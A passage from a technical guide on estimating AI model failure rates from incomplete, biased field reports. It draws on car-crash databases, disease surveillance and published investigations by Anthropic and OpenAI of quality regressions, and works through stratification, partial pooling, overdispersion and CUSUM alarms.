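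Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16, and the source of another 11 is unknown. Only two list telemetry as a source. One concerned a test of a system still in development, and the other concerned a crash that the driver reported, according to its description.

Over the same period Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and 83% of Tesla's reports listed telemetry as the source. The carmaker with the next highest count filed 99, and 17 others filed 31 or fewer each. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla, 54% of the vehicles had the equipment needed for Level 2 driving, so a shortage of such cars does not explain the low counts. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

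Telemetry probably does not explain the whole gap, though. About 415 of Tesla's reports did not list telemetry as a source, so Tesla would presumably have filed at least those without it. Those 415 are still four times as many as the next carmaker filed. Tesla drivers may use the system for more miles, crash more often per mile, or complain more readily, and nobody can separate these explanations without mileage figures.

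Telemetry also affects what a report contains. A car can transmit that an airbag deployed without transmitting whether anyone was hurt. In NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), companies had given injury severity for only 98 of the first 392 Level 2 crashes. Comparing two makers' proportions of serious crashes can therefore mislead as much as comparing their totals.

Sensitive equipment causes a different problem when researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers, because it detects minor crashes that people don't usually report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made this comparison with the order's data. IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than those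 people usually report to the police. This left about 165 of every 1,000 records.

A developer can compare deployers without estimating their reporting shares by counting only failures so serious that every deployer would notice and report them, such as large payments to the wrong supplier. But this may leave few failures to count. The comparison can also be unfair, because a deployer whose employees check every payment will have fewer wrong payments from the same number of model errors.

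IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardised monthly mileage by location. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that carmakers report the miles driven with automation engaged, but closed that recommendation in letters of April 2026, classing NHTSA's response as unacceptable (NTSB, 2026). Its new recommendations include telemetry that notifies the carmaker of every reportable crash, but they do not include mileage reports. Such telemetry would make carmakers' crash counts more comparable, but without mileage NHTSA still could not turn them into rates.

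### Correcting each group separately

A developer that measures its deployers' exposure is in a better position than NHTSA. In the running example, deployers with good monitoring account for 30 million of the 150 million tasks and 180 of the 300 reports, counting those still to arrive. The audit of 6 million random tasks found 48 failures, of which 12 had a report. The table splits these figures between these deployers and the rest.

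| | Good monitoring | Other deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (millions) | 30 | 120 |
| Completed reports | 180 | 120 |
| Reports per million tasks | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Failures found by the audit | 10 | 38 |
| Of these, reported | 7 | 5 |
| Estimated reporting share | 70% | 13% |
| Corrected failures per million tasks | 8.6 | 7.6 |

Deployers with good monitoring report failures at six times the rate of the others. Dividing each group's reported rate by its own reporting share nearly eliminates this gap. The true failure rate is 8 per million in both groups, and the small remaining difference comes from chance in the audit. If the developer had divided both reported rates by the overall share of 25%, it would have estimated 24 and 4 failures per million, which gives the right average over all tasks but keeps the sixfold gap.

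Statisticians call this approach stratification. The analyst divides the population into groups, or strata, estimates a rate for each and then combines the results:

overall failure rate = Σ (stratum's fraction of all tasks × stratum's failure rate)

The weighted average of the two groups' rates is 0.2 × 8.6 + 0.8 × 7.6 = 7.8 failures per million tasks. The weights have to be each group's share of exposure, not its share of deployers or reports. If the model failed 4 times per million tasks in the smaller group and 9 times in the larger one, the overall rate would be 8.0, but a simple average would give 6.5.

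The corrected comparison is uncertain because it depends on only 7 and 5 reported failures in the audit. The ratio between the two corrected rates is 1.1, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.9. This interval makes a sixfold difference implausible but is compatible with a twofold one.

The developer can narrow this range by adding reported and unreported failures within each group. The audit covered 1.2 million tasks at the well-monitored deployers and found 3 unreported failures, or 2.5 per million. It covered 4.8 million at the others and found 33, or 6.9 per million. Adding the reported failures gives 8.5 and 7.9 per million. The ratio is again 1.1, but the interval shrinks to roughly 0.7 to 1.7. The gain comes mostly from the other deployers, whose estimate now depends on 33 unreported failures in the audit instead of 5 reported ones. (These intervals leave out the uncertainty about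 reports still to arrive.)

The best way to divide an audit between groups depends on its purpose. Auditing 3 million tasks from each group would find about 24 failures in each and make the comparison between them more precise. But the standard error of the overall rate, estimated from the audit alone, would rise from about 1.2 to 1.3 per million, because the group with 80% of the tasks would have a smaller sample.

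For some comparisons, stratification works even without an audit. Consider two model versions that run side by side and fail equally often:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at deployers with good monitoring (millions) | 20 | 10 |
| Reports from these deployers | 120 | 60 |
| Tasks at other deployers (millions) | 20 | 100 |
| Reports from these deployers | 20 | 100 |
| All reports per million tasks | 3.5 | 1.5 |

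Within each group, the two versions have the same number of reports per million tasks, 6 at the deployers with good monitoring and 1 at the others. Version A seems to fail more than twice as often only when the groups are combined. The developer can make this comparison without knowing the reporting shares, as long as deployers in the same group are equally likely to report a failure of either version.

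The developer should group deployers by facts it knows independently of their report counts, such as whether a deployer runs an automatic checker or reconciles its accounts every day. If it classed every deployer with few reports as poorly monitored, it would include some that monitor well and have few failures. Dividing their report counts by 13% would make their failure rates look several times too high.

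### Deployers with few failures

A deployer may want to know the model's failure rate in its own product rather than a group average. Estimating each deployer's rate separately gives erratic results, because a small deployer may send no reports in one quarter and six in the next by chance. Using the group average for every deployer hides real differences between them. Partial pooling moves each deployer's estimate part of the way towards the group average, and moves it furthest for deployers with the least data.

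With a gamma distribution of rates and Poisson counts, as in the Bayesian nowcast, the estimate for one deployer is

reported failures per million tasks = (*a* + reports) / (*b* + tasks in millions)

The group average is *a*/*b*. The analyst estimates *b* from how much the deployers' rates differ beyond chance, and a small *b* means they differ a lot. For the deployers with good monitoring, *a* = 12 and *b* = 2 would give an average of 6 reports per million.

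| Tasks (millions) | Reports | Deployer's own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 8.5 |

The deployer with six reports has the highest rate before pooling, but the deployer with 90 has the highest pooled rate because its 10 million tasks provide much stronger evidence of an above-average rate. Pooling also raises the estimate for the deployer with no reports from zero to 4.8.

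*Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2021) applies the same idea to lifetimes. In its hierarchical model, each type of product has its own lifetime distribution, but the parameters of these distributions come from a shared distribution estimated from all types together. The estimate for a type with few failures therefore also uses data from the other types.

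In one application, Lewis-Beck and colleagues applied the hierarchical model to hard drives at Backblaze, an online backup company. Some drives have manufacturing defects and fail early, while the rest eventually wear out. The model gives each type of drive its own proportion of defective drives and its own wear-out distribution, but assumes that defects cause early failures at the same pace in all types. They fitted it to data up to March 2016 from types with at least three failures, then predicted the number of failures in each of the next 26 weeks. Each week they removed drives that had failed or that Backblaze had retired, because counting those as still at risk would have made the predictions too high.

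For the two drive types that Lewis-Beck and colleagues show in detail, the 95% prediction intervals contained the observed numbers of failures. For a third type, their model predicted far too few failures in the first ten weeks. They note that they treated all drives of one type as interchangeable, although production batches or conditions in the storage facility may have differed. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it pools data from a deployer that reads printed invoices with data from one that reads medical scans. If the scans are much harder to read, pooling will make the failure rate of the deployer that reads them look too low.

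Lewis-Beck and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. Predictions for a group could be poor when it had only a few failures, and they improved at around ten failures per group. In another simulation, they kept one of five groups at six expected failures and increased the number in the other four. The prediction intervals for the unchanged group became more reliable because the additional failures improved the model's estimate of how groups typically differ.

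### When pooling spreads the reporting bias

Backblaze runs the drives itself and records data on all of them every day, so it should miss few failures. Lewis-Beck and colleagues also predicted warranty returns for 63,132 systems, using data that depended on when customers made claims. Their model predicted too few returns in June and July, and they suspect the cause was delayed reporting, which the model did not account for.

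Differences in reporting shares cause a larger error when a developer pools reports from all deployers. Suppose the developer uses the overall average of 2.0 reports per million tasks as the centre, again with *b* = 2, and then divides each pooled rate by the overall reporting share of 25%. The table compares four deployers where the model's true failure rate is 8 per million tasks, assuming each sends exactly its expected number of reports.

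| Deployer | Expected reports | Estimate with one overall share | Estimate with audited shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring, 0.5 million tasks | 3 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| Good monitoring, 10 million tasks | 60 | 21.3 | 8.4 |
| Other, 0.5 million tasks | 0.5 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Other, 10 million tasks | 10 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

If partial pooling assumes that all deployers report the same share of failures, its errors are largest for the deployers with the most data. It relies more on a deployer's own reports as they accumulate, and the number of reports depends on the deployer's monitoring as well as on how often the model fails. The pooled average is also biased, both for deployers that report most failures and for those that report few, because it mixes the two groups.

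The last column uses a different formula, which includes the reporting share:

failures per million tasks = (*a* + reports) / (*b* + tasks in millions × reporting share)

The prior is centred on the audited rate of 8 per million, with *a* = 16 and *b* = 2. For a deployer with good monitoring, 10 million tasks count as 7 million fully observed ones. For another deployer, the same number of tasks counts as only 1.3 million, so its estimate stays closer to the audited rate.

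A full hierarchical model also treats the reporting shares as uncertain. It lets failure rates vary around one average, and reporting shares around a separate average for each type of monitoring. The field reports help estimate the product of the failure rate and the reporting share, and the audit helps estimate each separately. Without the audit, the estimates would again depend on the analyst's prior assumptions about the shares.

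Even this model can give a wrong estimate for a single deployer. Suppose a deployer with good monitoring switches off its automatic checker, so that it reports 35% of its failures instead of the 70% the developer assumes. With 10 million tasks, it would send about 28 reports, and the formula would give 4.9 failures per million instead of 8. An audit that finds ten failures in the whole group is too small to reveal this. Before calling one deployer's product safer than another's, the developer should audit both.

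### A public database tested against compulsory reports

Public databases compiled from news stories have the same problem, because journalists cover some failures far more than others. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with reports from California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report every collision within ten days. The monthly counts from the two sources barely correlate (0.12).

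Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", by its number of incidents and recent trend. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was only 0.06.

They then used an algorithm to find abrupt changes in each series, which found five in the California data and three in the database. Only two of the dates coincided. One change in the California data, in August 2023, probably reflects the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise's operations. The database shows no corresponding change. It does contain the crash that led Cruise to withdraw, but a crash counts as one incident no matter how much attention it attracts.

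Some of the disagreement between the phases was unavoidable. The database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months that the researchers compared, and their rules put all of these months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California received at least one report every month, so it had no months in that phase. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, when chance would produce about 8 agreements. That is slightly better than the overall figure suggests, but still too few to rule out luck. (The researchers date the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85.)

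Small monthly counts also reduce the correlation. If California received an average of 10 reports a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists covered a random 6% of the collisions, the expected correlation would be about 0.37. So a low correlation does not prove that press coverage is biased. The two sources may also cover different crashes, because Abraham and colleagues describe removing supervised Teslas and incidents outside California only in a later part of their analysis.

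Whether the cause is selective coverage or small numbers, a rise or fall in the database's monthly count provides almost no information about the number of collisions, and even less about collisions per mile. This evidence comes from one technology and one database, but self-driving cars are an unusually favourable case because their crashes happen in public and often leave visible damage. A chatbot's wrong answer to a private question is much less likely to become news.

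Abraham and colleagues nevertheless argue that people who know the technology can use such a database to judge how a risk is developing. Their example is self-driving incidents. They assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that the number of incidents therefore depends mainly on the miles driven. They use the places and companies named in the reports to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival as shown by an incident in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after the crash of October 2023. They think two of these events match especially important changes in the data.

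The match is weak evidence. The nearest changes in the California data are December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months from the Cruise events. With five changes in just over six years, about three quarters of months lie within six months of one, so two dates picked at random would often match just as well. The Waymo incident predates the comparison. Abraham and colleagues write about a panel of experts but report no test with one, and they chose the turning points themselves, in hindsight.

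Their assumption also limits what the method can detect. An expert who assumes that cars do not become more dangerous must attribute any rise in incidents to more driving. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk. That can still be useful to a developer of downloadable models, which may learn from news reports that a hospital or a bank has started to use its model, but the developer cannot use the same reasoning to detect that a new version fails more often.

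In a fair test, several experts would read the incident reports without the compulsory data and write down, for each period, whether collisions per mile were rising or falling. Researchers would then compare the experts' answers with the California figures and with a simple rule, such as always predicting no change. Abraham and colleagues suggest studying Level 2 driver assistance next because it has more incidents, but the reports under NHTSA's order could not supply the correct answers for that test, since they lack mileage and depend on each carmaker's telemetry.

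## Deciding whether a rise in reports means a worse model

In May, the model in the running example again handles 80 million tasks. By the end of the month, the developer has 96 reports of May failures, compared with the 64 it would have at the old rate. From these, the chain ladder projects a total of 240 reports, or 3.0 per million tasks instead of 2.0. The developer should roll back whatever changed if the model has become worse, but otherwise a rollback would disrupt every deployer without benefit.

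### Four ways to get 96 reports

Health departments have the same problem when they receive more case reports than usual. *Lesson 6*, a training chapter on outbreaks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), warns that the excess may not be an outbreak. Reporting procedures, the case definition, public awareness or diagnostic tests may have changed. A new doctor or nurse may report more consistently than others. The population may also have grown, as it does in resorts and college towns.

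Each row of this table would produce the developer's 96 reports:

| What happened in May | Failures in May | May reports about earlier months | June reports about May | Failures in an audit of 6 million May tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails 12 times per million tasks instead of 8 | 960 | 68 | 72 | 72 |
| Publicity raises the reporting share from 25% to 37.5% | 640 | 102 | 72 | 48 |
| Deployers forward new reports faster, so 60% arrive in the first month instead of 40% | 640 | 68 | 32 | 48 |
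| One deployer's checker catches 32 extra failures with the same cause and reports them all at once | 672 | 68 | 48 | 50 |

The developer can't see the number of failures, but it can obtain the other three figures. Reports about earlier months are available at once. Publicity increases these reports because customers who hear about wrong totals also recheck their April invoices, but a defect introduced on 1 May can't cause failures in April.

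If reporting has become faster, few further reports about May will arrive in June. Discovery dates would reveal the change sooner. Some nowcasts allow for changing delays. The one in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023), for example, uses only data from a recent period as long as the longest delay it allows. It would adapt if the faster reporting lasted, but at the end of May no May failure is old enough to show the new pattern.

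The 32 reports with one cause stand out when somebody reads them, because they come from one deployer and concern, say, one supplier's new invoice layout. The chain ladder exaggerates their effect by multiplying them by 2.5 as if more were still to come, although the checker has already reported them all. The final count for May would be 192, or 2.4 per million tasks.

An audit is the best way to tell a higher failure rate from a higher reporting share, but even an audit of 6 million tasks leaves some doubt. If it found 72 failures and an earlier audit of the same size had found 48, the difference would be only 2.2 standard errors.

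A change in the mix of deployers could also explain the rise. Deployers with good monitoring send 6.0 reports per million tasks and account for 20% of all tasks, while the others send 1.0 per million. If the well-monitored share grew to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 (0.4 × 6.0 + 0.6 × 1.0) with no change in the model or in deployers' reporting habits. Calculating the rate separately for each group would reveal this, because neither group's rate would have changed.

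### How far publicity can raise reports

Philips recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because the foam inside them could break down. From 2011 to April 2021, it had submitted 30 reports of the problem to the FDA, the US medical device regulator. By the end of September 2023, the FDA had received more than 116,000 further reports, according to its *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). Philips (2022) says the steep increase came after its public statements in April 2021 and the recall notice that June.

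Foam may well deteriorate as machines age, but ageing can't plausibly explain a jump from 3 reports a year to about 1,600 a month. Reports peaked at around 16,000 a month between May and July 2022, a year after the recall. The share of reports that involved a death also rose, from about 0.1% in those three months to 1.6% in the third quarter of 2023.

An AI developer can recognise this kind of rise more easily if it keeps a dated list of its public statements, major news stories and changes to its feedback form. To tell the effect of publicity from that of a faulty version, it needs to know both when each failure happened and when the report arrived. Publicity on 15 May increases the number of reports received from that day on, including reports of earlier failures, while a faulty version released that day increases the number of reports of failures that happen from then on, however late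 those reports arrive.

### One defect in every copy

If none of these explanations fits, the 96 reports could still be due to chance. Assuming independent failures, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With 64 reports expected, the standard error is √64 = 8, so the excess of 32 is 4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce 96 or more reports in about one month in 9,000.

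But failures of an AI model are not independent, because all copies share the same weights. If one copy misreads a new invoice layout, the others probably will too, so many deployers may have the same failure in the same week. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities gives the wrong probability that they all fail. For the same reason, a second copy of the model used to check the first will probably miss many of the first copy's errors.

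Shared defects cause overdispersion (extra variation in counts). Analysts measure it with the dispersion factor φ, the variance divided by the mean. It is 1 for a Poisson distribution. If the variance is three times larger, the same excess is much less remarkable:

- φ = 1: 32 / √64 = 4.0 standard errors
- φ = 3: 32 / √(3 × 64) = 2.3 standard errors

Such a month would now occur by chance about once in 50 months. This still slightly overstates the evidence, because the developer estimated the 64 from the 120 same-month reports it received from January to April. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate reduces the two figures to 3.2 and 1.9.

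Fairly small clusters can produce a φ of 3. For example, if 10 of every 45 reports come from one defect and the other 35 have separate causes, φ is (35 × 1² + 1 × 10²) / 45 = 3, because a cluster adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its size.

More data solve this problem only if the batches stay small. Suppose a shared cause raises or lowers the failure rate of all deployers together, by about 18% in a typical month. With 64 expected reports, φ is again about 3. With 640, φ is about 21, and a 50% rise is only 2.8 standard errors above the expected count. If failures were independent, it would be 12.6 standard errors above. A developer with ten times as many customers would therefore be only slightly better at recognising an unusual month.

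Analysts estimate φ by comparing past counts with a model's predictions:

φ = Σ ((observed − expected)² / expected) / (number of counts − number of fitted parameters)

In their regression of self-driving disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error of each company's trend per mile by √φ.

| Company | Disengagements | φ | Monthly trend (log scale) | Standard error if independent | Corrected standard error |
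|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring instead of reporting progress, because its corrected decline is indistinguishable from zero. Pony AI's counts were the most overdispersed, but its decline was steep enough to remain distinguishable from zero after the correction. The correction factor doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from clustered months, a changing fleet or different routes.

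The developer in the example has data from only four earlier months, far too few to estimate φ. It could use a value from an earlier version with similar deployers, or test whether its decision would change for any φ between 1 and 5.

A defect can still do harm when φ is high. If 32 reports describe the same misread layout, the model did fail more in May, and the developer should fix the defect however often such batches occur. The correction helps in judging whether the model has become worse in general.

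### Models that change under the same name

Comparing May with April assumes that the same system ran in both months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider can make without renaming a model, including fine-tuning, a new system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), quantization (storing the weights less precisely), and distillation (training one model to imitate another). Updates to the serving software or hardware can also alter the output.

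In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer a particular model. They asked for one token and the probabilities the model gave to its most likely choices. Because these probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared the average of 24 replies with the average of the next 24 and flagged only differences far outside the endpoint's usual range.

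Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method doesn't show whether a change made answers worse. In one case the decoded text differed but the probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

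A deployer could run this check for about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned the probabilities it requires. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only ordinary answers to a fixed set of prompts. The method accumulates evidence in e-values, statistics whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. Analysts can check the evidence after every answer without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

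A developer that controls the serving system can label every response with the weights, system prompt, default settings, software build and type of server used. If a report includes a request identifier, the developer can then look up the exact configuration. For other reports, the developer can infer the configuration from the platform and the date of failure. The date of receipt would be misleading. If a new version replaced the old one on 1 May, 68 of the 164 reports received that month would concern the old version.

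When the model version changes, the developer can start a new series of reports or link the new version's series to the old one. Starting over is safer when the new version does different work or fails in different ways, because users may notice a different share of its failures. But it leaves the developer with very few reports for the first weeks. Linking requires running both versions side by side for a time. If the new version generates 1.2 times as many reports per task during the overlap, the developer can multiply the old series by 1.2 to make the two comparable. Errors accumulate with each link, so four links with a standard error of 10% each have a combined standard error of about 20%.

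A staged rollout provides this overlap and is also the best test of a new version. The developer randomly assigns some tasks to the new version and the rest to the old one. Publicity, faster reporting and a new invoice layout then affect both versions, so their effects largely cancel out in the comparison. Deployers shouldn't know which version handled a task, because they might check the new one more carefully.

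Suppose each version handles half of May's tasks and the new one fails 12 times per million instead of 8. By the end of May, the developer would have 48 reports about the new version and 32 about the old one, a difference of only 1.8 standard errors even if failures are independent. Once all reports have arrived, the counts would be 120 and 80, or 2.8 standard errors apart. A rollout to 5% of tasks would be too small to detect this difference, since it would produce about 5 early reports, compared with 3 at the old version's rate. It would reveal a version that fails ten times as often as the old one, since 32 early reports would then arrive.

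### Anthropic's two investigations

Anthropic has twice published an account of how it traced a rise in complaints to its own changes. In August and September 2025, the causes were three faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. In March and April 2026, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were three changes to products built on the models, mainly the coding agent Claude Code.

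| Change | Began | Anthropic's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | Fix from 4 September |
| A wrong setting occasionally produced stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August 2025 | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |
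| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | Reversal on 7 April |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for an hour | 26 March 2026 | Fix on 10 April |
| A new system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | Reversal on 20 April |

The routing fault of August 2025 affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. If misrouted requests failed ten times as often as others, the overall failure rate would have risen by 7%. In the running example, that would add fewer than 5 reports to the 64 expected, well within chance variation. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Under the same assumption, the failure rate would then have more than doubled.

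The share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults of 2025 didn't affect either platform. Someone comparing complaints per request across platforms might therefore have traced the problem to Anthropic's own servers, although complaints from cloud customers are harder for a developer to see.

Errors in a small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user who sends 45 messages, each with an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, has a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. But the errors were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Some users had a much worse experience than others, so user reports seemed to contradict one another.

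Anthropic says the first reports, in early August, were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in how traffic was distributed. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random deterioration.

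Testing didn't help much either. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but the evaluations were noisy and didn't show the problems users were reporting. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give a correct final answer. Engineers also couldn't freely look for failures to reproduce, because of the limits on reading conversations that no user had flagged.

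The compiler bug was especially hard to pin down because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the cause was fixed. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as a precaution. The routing error lasted 30 days before its first fix or rollback, the stray characters 8 days and the compiler bug 9 or 10.

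In 2026 the model weights and the API were unaffected, which Anthropic says it could confirm immediately. It does not say what share of traffic the three product changes affected. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and the combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, and the reports were again hard to distinguish from normal variation at first.

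Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. It reversed the decision when users said they preferred the higher setting. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

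The limit on answer length had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, to have more staff use the public version, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence.

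A failure-rate series labelled only "Sonnet 4" or "Opus 4.6" would have shown no version change during any of these episodes. In both investigations, Anthropic credits users' detailed reports with helping to find the causes, and the content of those reports was more useful than their number.

### Complaints without one large cause

Public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI's product metrics and its own use showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team found no single large fault that would explain a consistent decline.

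OpenAI's team found several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also changed how they used Codex. They connected it to more external tools, and more of their sessions grew so long that the software had to summarise the earlier conversation, which reduced performance each time. A deployer's failure rate can therefore rise because its tasks have become harder, even if the model is the same.

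OpenAI also encouraged people to use an improved feedback command, because it wanted enough reports to spot anomalies on any type of hardware. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Encouraging reports was a good way to find causes, but it made report counts useless for comparing October with September.

Failing to find a large fault doesn't prove that there was none. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch says he traced a regression to a security measure in the Codex command-line program. By his account, the measure first shipped on 1 October 2025 and was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. He reported the cause, with benchmarks, in January 2026.

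### An alarm that accumulates evidence

A developer that checks its reports every week will eventually see a high count by chance, so it needs a rule for when to investigate. Many surveillance systems raise an alarm when a single week's count exceeds a threshold. This method can fail when reports arrive late. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence* explains that the count may stay below the threshold until most reports have arrived. In the example, 96 reports seem reassuring compared with the 160 expected from a complete month.

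The developer can count reports by date of receipt, as the outbreak system in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* does every weekend. Counting by date of failure instead requires a model of the delays, but it keeps a backlog of old failures from looking like a new problem. The delay model is simpler if the developer counts only reports that arrive within a fixed time of the failure. Suppose 40% arrive within two weeks. With 20 million tasks a week and 2.0 eventual reports per million tasks, the developer expects 16 such reports about each week's failures.

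The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable in any one week:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + (reports − expected) / standard deviation − *k*)

The developer investigates when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. Subtracting *k* each week makes the sum fall back towards zero when counts are normal. Analysts usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations, so *k* is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

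If φ is 3, the standard deviation of the weekly count is √(3 × 16) = 6.9. A 50% rise increases the count from 16 reports a week to 24, which adds 8/6.9 − 0.5 = 0.65 to the sum each week. The sum is 2.6 after the four weeks of May and exceeds a limit of 4 in the seventh week. The two-week wait for reports delays the alarm to the ninth week.

A lower limit would bring the alarm forward, but also cause more false alarms. Analysts describe this trade-off with the average run length, which SAS, a statistics software company, defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. For normally distributed counts, the approximate values are:

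| Limit *h* | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a 50% rise, plus two weeks' wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 4 | 335 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 931 weeks | 8 weeks |

A developer that ignored overdispersion and used a standard deviation of 4 would get a false alarm about every 27 weeks with *h* = 4, instead of every 335. Real counts also have more very high values than a normal distribution, so the developer should simulate its own false-alarm rate before choosing a limit. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes CUSUM versions for Poisson and negative binomial counts.

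Disease surveillance shows a similar trade-off. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared a negative binomial CUSUM with a family of simpler algorithms on data from Western Australia. The CUSUM's signals more closely matched epidemiologists' judgments of which periods were outbreaks, but the simpler algorithms were quicker to signal the outbreaks they detected within the first week.

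Running more charts produces more false alarms. With 50 independent charts, one for each large deployer or type of failure, and *h* = 4, the developer can expect a false alarm about every seven weeks. Alarms are more useful if they come with the counts that triggered them, broken down by deployer, version and cause. *Early Detection of Reliability Problems Using Information From Warranty Databases* (2001) suggests graphs for this purpose and illustrates them with car warranty claims.

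Frequent updates make a rise harder to detect. If the developer releases a new version every month and resets the sum each time, a 50% rise will usually not last long enough to set off an alarm. The developer should therefore also keep a chart that runs across versions. Anthropic's three product changes in 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. At the volume of the running example, a chart that needs nine weeks to detect a 50% rise would have missed all three unless the failure rate had risen by much more than that.

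## Combining reports with tests and with the usage the developer can see

Field reports can take weeks to show that a model has become worse. The developer also has its own tests and the traffic it can see, such as conversations in its own app. Neither directly shows what happens at deployers, so the developer has to adjust both before combining them with reports.

### Reweighting visible traffic

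Suppose the developer in the running example also has its own app, where it examines 20 million tasks and finds 85 failures, or 4.25 per million. The same model fails 8 times per million tasks for deployers, because they use it for different work.

| | Chat | Agent tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tasks examined (millions) | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Failures found | 28 | 57 | 85 |
| Failures per million tasks | 2.0 | 9.5 | 4.25 |
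| Share of visible tasks | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Share of unseen tasks | 20% | 80% | 100% |

To estimate the unseen rate, the developer uses the weighted average from stratification, with visible failure rates and unseen shares:

unseen rate = 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 8.0

Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in populations of different ages.

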